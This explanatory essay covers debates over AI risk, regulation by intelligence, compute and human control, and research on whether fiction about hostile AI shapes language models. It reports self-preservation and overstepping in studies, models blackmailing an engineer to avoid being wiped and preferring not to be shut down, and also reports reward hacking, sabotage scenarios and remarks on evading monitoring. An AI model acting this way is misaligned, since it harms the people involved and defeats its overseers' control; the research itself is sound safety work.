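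People on both sides of the debate make claims about intelligence. Koçak and colleagues found one pessimistic argument in six chains of reasoning from four speakers. In this argument, AI passes human intelligence and people can't control it, because a far more intelligent being can predict and exploit less intelligent ones. Three speakers argued the opposite, that a machine can be highly intelligent without being free to do as it likes. They concluded that the danger would come from losing control of the machine, and that people can keep control.

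The most common pessimistic argument, which appeared in 14 chains from 12 speakers, also requires the machine to have goals that conflict with human welfare. So most pessimists on the podcast don't rest their case on intelligence alone. Only four chains followed the pattern of Skynet or Frankenstein's monster, in which the machine simply turns hostile.

Definitions account for only about 4% of the root disagreements, which is surprising given how easily arguments about AI switch between meanings of "intelligence". But speakers left about 40% of their definitions unstated, a higher share than for any other kind of premise except values. Two people may use the word differently without either noticing, and a language model might also fail to detect the difference.

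Two doctoral students checked whether the models had reported the arguments faithfully in 200 of the extracted chains, and accepted 196 without reservation. That is easier than deciding what two people basically disagree about. The guests are also a peculiar sample, since one podcaster chose them all. Still, a separate project, which brought opposing experts together for months but changed few minds, reached much the same conclusion.

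Experts who agree that superior intelligence brings overwhelming power can still disagree about what governments should do. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe two groups who hold this view. One group expects people to lose control of superintelligence and so fears extinction. The other expects its makers to keep control, so that the first country to build it could disarm all the others. To illustrate how large that advantage might be, Amadori and colleagues quote a paper by Dan Hendrycks and others, which compares the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. A government that expects people to lose control has a reason to ban superintelligence, while one that expects to keep control has a reason to build it first or stop its rivals from doing so. A third group, which expects AI to take over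 many jobs without overturning the balance of power, worries more about unemployment and manipulation.

### Rules about how well a machine thinks

Some proposals to restrict AI define the danger by a system's level of intelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement, signed by Hinton and Bengio, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, described as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely, and strong public support.

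A rule with this definition would be hard to enforce in time. Nobody can test a system before it exists, and one that passes the test might already be too powerful to ban. Developers could also argue that their system was still worse than people at something. The uneven "strange intelligence" that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect might be dangerous for years without meeting the definition.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to deal with this in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026 but which has not become law. Besides superintelligence, it would outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Officials could then act earlier, but the ban would also cover more harmless systems. The magazine *Reason* objected in a headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on AI that builds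 better AI a priority for the next Congress. That ban would target the loop Good described in 1965, rather than a level of intelligence.

The European Union uses computing power as a stand-in. Under its AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. A common estimate of the operations is

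$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and fall just below the line. One with twice as many parameters would be well above it.

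Officials can work out this number before training starts, which they can't do with intelligence. But it measures the computing used in training, and what a given amount of computing can achieve keeps changing. Better methods can produce an equally capable model with less computing, and a model can also do better by reasoning for longer when it answers. A small model that specialises in designing viruses could be more dangerous than a huge one that writes advertisements. The Act partly allows for this, because officials can add models below the threshold and developers can argue that a model above it is safe.

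Legislators had a good practical reason to base the threshold on compute, which they could count, so it would be a mistake to attribute their choice to science fiction. The AI Act also restricts what people may do with AI, however intelligent it is, and bans some uses outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring.

### Rules about what a machine may do

Other rules reserve some decisions for people, regardless of how intelligent the machine is. In 2024, US president Joe Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this. Trump spoke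 of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control.

A rule like this could apply to both Colossus and a cheap drone that recognises trucks, but its effect depends heavily on what "involved" means. If a system proposes 100 targets an hour, an officer who has to approve them all has 36 seconds for each. The officer would still make every decision, but might only have time to agree. Someone who launches a drone and lets it choose a target is arguably involved too.

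Scientists from China and the West proposed a different kind of limit at a meeting in Beijing in 2024. One of their red lines, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, is that AI systems shouldn't substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. This would cover the small virus-designing model that a compute threshold would miss. But someone would have to test for that ability safely, and knowledge that helps make a weapon often helps make a vaccine too.

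The table applies three of these rules to four cases, on the assumption that governments enforce them.

| Case | Ban on superintelligence | EU compute threshold | Human decision over military force |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stock-selling program of 2010 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A drone that chooses its own target | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A superintelligence that only gives advice | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered if people make the final decision |
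| Cheap AI workers that gradually replace people | Covered only if they are superhuman at nearly everything | Some covered, but with no limit on how many jobs they take | Not covered |

The EU's law exempts military systems, so it would not cover the drone even if training it had taken an enormous amount of computing. None of the three rules would have prevented the flash crash. The circuit breakers introduced after the crash also regulate actions, though more narrowly, and they halt trading regardless of how intelligent the seller is.

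A superintelligent adviser is the hardest case for rules that reserve decisions for people. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an adviser without access to weapons or bank accounts has little power, and people can reject its advice. But if the intelligence gap makes control impossible, people may approve whatever it recommends and believe they made the decision themselves. A legislator who isn't sure which view is right has some reason to want both a ban on superintelligence and a requirement for human approval, because the ban wouldn't affect the drones used in Ukraine and the approval requirement works only if the machine waits for approval.

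## How stories about hostile machines affect the models trained on them

Stories about hostile AI could affect language models as well as voters and legislators, because companies train the models on huge amounts of internet text. That text includes scripts and summaries of *2001* and *The Terminator*, along with decades of argument about whether AI will turn on people. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* raises the possibility that models learn from such text how people expect an AI to behave, and then behave that way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means an AI acting against what its makers or users want.

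### How a model could come to play the villain

In pretraining, a model learns to predict how text continues. Anthropic compares the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete. In later training, developers use example conversations and rewards to turn this predictor into a helpful assistant.

Predicting a story well requires predicting what its characters will do. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, users are talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing.

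In a simplified form, the chance of a given response is a weighted average over the characters that might be speaking:

$$P(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{c}P(c\mid\text{prompt})\,P(\text{response}\mid c,\text{prompt})$$

Suppose a prompt gives a 20% weight to a hostile AI character that lies 90% of the time, and an 80% weight to an honest assistant character that lies 1% of the time. The model will lie in about 19% of its responses. If later training cuts the hostile character's weight to 2%, the figure falls to about 3%. A prompt that resembles the start of a thriller might push the weight back up.

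Of the hostile machines in fiction, a language model can imitate only those that are dangerous because of their intelligence. It has no body, so it can't throw rocks at ships like Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth. But most of what HAL does in *2001* is talk, and a model can produce calm, reasonable-sounding lies as easily as any other text.

Models can pick up behaviour from descriptions alone. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a company called Latent makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes played a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, probably because the training data included transcripts from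 that research.

### What fictional machines decide

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) used bad decisions by fictional machines to build a test for real ones in *SciFi-Benchmark*. They had Google's Gemini model recall what AIs and robots decide in 824 works, mostly fiction but including some science books. A language model then labelled the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 of the works. The most common reason was misinterpreting instructions (14.8%), followed by sacrificing some people for a supposed greater good (14.6%). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1% and strategic advantage for 0.3%. A model that copied the average fictional machine would therefore misinterpret instructions far more often than it would seek strategic advantage.

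The comparison with a current model is much smaller, with 51 questions from six works, including *The Terminator*, *2001*, *R.U.R.* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Three people judged which possible answers were desirable, and the main results cover only the answers on which they all agreed. The fictional machines' decisions matched these judgements 21.2% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro's verdicts matched them 79.4% of the time, or 95.8% when it could check answers against an AI-revised version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Random guessing would match about 50% of the time.

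Most of these six works are famous for disastrous machines, so the 21.2% is weak evidence about science fiction in general. Gemini also knew the stories already and got some of them wrong, claiming that Skynet wanted to protect the planet instead of itself. More importantly, it judged possible actions without taking any. When Sermanet and colleagues told it to swap its ideas of good and bad, its score fell to 23.3%, almost as low as the fictional machines'. A model can evidently recognise that Skynet was wrong and still argue Skynet's side when prompted.

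### Changing what a model reads

A better test is to train similar models on different amounts of writing about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For one version, they removed most text about AI, along with unfriendly portrayals of other non-human minds, and replaced the affected documents, about 9% of the pretraining set, with other text. For other versions, they kept the ordinary text and added AI-written documents in which AIs behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. These documents resembled research papers, news articles, film summaries and science fiction, and made up about 1% of the training text.

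Tice and colleagues then asked the models 4,174 questions about what an AI should do, each with a good and a bad option. The bad option usually had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. One question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, asks an AI that is designing its successor whether the successor should be faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

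The table shows how often each version chose the bad option. The added documents covered the same situations as the questions based on articles, but Tice and colleagues wrote none for the questions based on textbooks. The last column gives results after later training, when the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after later training |
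|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad-AI documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad-AI documents added only near the end of pretraining | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Good-AI documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

A model that picked answers at random would choose the bad option half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% is closer to chance than to a consistent preference for the bad option. Still, the model trained on little text about AI chose the bad option less often, which suggests that training on existing writing about AI does some harm. The filter removed news, research and fiction together, so nobody can tell from this result how much of the harm came from stories.

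The effect of adding bad examples depended on when they appeared in training. Examples spread throughout pretraining raised the rate by only six points on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook ones. After later training, the model given these examples did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. But when the examples came only near the end of pretraining, the model was worse than the ordinary one both before and after later training. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance differences between runs may explain some of these results.

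Good examples had by far the largest effect, and the effect extended to the textbook questions. But those questions covered the same kinds of danger in the same format as the others, so the result doesn't show that the model would behave well in an office or a laboratory. Training on the good examples also lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

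Long fiction worked much less well than short, direct documents. In one experiment, Tice and colleagues used public-domain novels altered to include kindly AIs, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. They think models may learn little from such books because so much of the text is about scenery, plot and other characters. If so, models should also learn little from novels about murderous AIs, although a larger model might learn more from both kinds.

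### Blackmail and bedtime stories

In 2025, Anthropic reported that much more capable models from several companies, which can act as well as answer questions, sometimes blackmailed people in invented scenarios. In one scenario, the model reads company emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for Claude 4's blackmail. Its safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with expectations from pretraining. They favour the third explanation. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with hardly any examples of an AI using software tools to act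 on its own. They think the model, faced with Kyle's emails, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would.

In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude. The temptation was the same under either name, so the new name seems to have weakened the model's link to the character Anthropic had trained.

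Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model on AI-written stories about AIs that live up to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Other AI-written documents explained the constitution. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but training on a large mixture of the stories and documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories described how the AI reached its decisions and stayed calm in difficult conversations. They aren't sure whether those details mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

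Including the AI's reasons in training examples also helped when the examples weren't fiction. When the researchers trained a model on examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the tests, the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples included more of the AI's ethical reasoning. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma worked as well as training on a far larger set of examples resembling the tests.

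Press coverage made the link between fiction and model behavior sound firmer than it is. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic as mainly blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." But training on stories about well-behaved AI could reduce blackmail even if hostile stories hadn't caused it. To test directly whether they did, Anthropic would have to train a comparable model without the hostile stories and put it in the same scenarios.

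### Rewards, people and plain reasoning

Rewards are the main rival explanation. A model that gets points for finishing tasks may learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking, even without stories about machines that cheat. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic built such a model to find out how bad its behaviour could get, and that it behaved very badly. That model was presumably also trained on plenty of science fiction, so rewards and stories may both have contributed.

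Kutasov and colleagues rejected rewards as the cause of the blackmail partly because misbehaviour kept falling when they trained models further with rewards. But that experiment used tasks designed to make models harmless, so it can't rule out that rewards for other work, such as programming, had made earlier models more ruthless. They also don't claim that good stories would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

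In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarised, the AI researcher Owain Evans guesses that most sophisticated behaviour in models works through characters, with no hidden alien mind underneath. But he thinks reward hacking may show a motive that the assistant character doesn't fully include.

Models could also have learned a will to survive from stories about people. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used a method that estimates which training texts contributed most to a particular answer. For an answer in which a model preferred not to be shut down, one of the top passages featured an AI called HAL 9000. Another was about a man close to dying of thirst who watches a snake and has no strength left to run. According to Quanta Magazine, stories about AIs with a will to survive reveal more about ourselves than about language models.

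A science fiction writer commenting on Transformer's article argues that stories are irrelevant, because AIs resist shutdown in both fiction and reality for the same reason: resisting makes sense for almost any goal. This is instrumental convergence again, and it may well matter more as models get better at planning. But it doesn't explain why changing an AI's name should change how often it misbehaves, since the name doesn't affect what the AI stands to gain.

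Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the publication Transformer that misbehaviour in current models looks suspiciously like what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may look mainly for the misbehaviour they expect, or the models may have learned it from the predictions. Turner called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical" before Tice and colleagues published their results.

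### What to filter and what to write

Developers could remove hostile-AI text from the training data, label it as bad so that a model learns not to imitate it, or outweigh it with good examples. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples worked much better than removal, and doing both worked only slightly better than adding good examples alone. Their good examples often showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. A model can't learn from such examples if developers have removed every mention of an AI considering harm.

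Removing writing about hostile machines from training data also leaves a model ignorant of the subject. Researchers increasingly use AI to study AI safety, and a model that had never read about deception by machines would be little help in detecting it. The case is stronger for removing detailed accounts of how developers monitor their models. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI security, told Transformer that a hostile model without that information would have to work out for itself how to evade monitoring, and might make mistakes that exposed it.

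*Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that more capable models might recognise invented examples added to their training data as propaganda and come to distrust the people who made them. Nobody has shown this happening. Stories that are obviously fiction, like the ones Kutasov and colleagues used, should be less risky than fake news reports because they don't present invented events as real.

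Ed Finn, who co-wrote the 2023 study of science fiction and AI policy, wants people to tell more varied stories about AI. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026), he complains that models were trained on thousands of frightening tales in which an AI is a character. Better stories might also be good for human readers, but developers don't need to wait for novelists to write them. Anthropic generated its 12,000 stories with a language model.

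The evidence gives writers little reason to censor themselves. The bad-AI documents that Tice and colleagues spread through pretraining came to about 5 billion tokens, equivalent to roughly 38,000 novels of 100,000 words each, and they raised the rate of bad choices by at most six percentage points. One more story about a killer robot will make no measurable difference. Smaller amounts of text can have a larger effect near the end of pretraining, but developers choose the training text at that stage.

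Staying silent about real risks would do much more harm than writing about them. Anthropic's blackmail scenario is itself a story about a hostile AI, and publishing it added to the text that future models may learn from. The scenario also exposed a fault in models that companies were already selling, and gave Anthropic a way to measure whether its repairs worked. If Anthropic had kept the result private to protect future training data, its competitors would have had less reason to look for the same fault in their own models.
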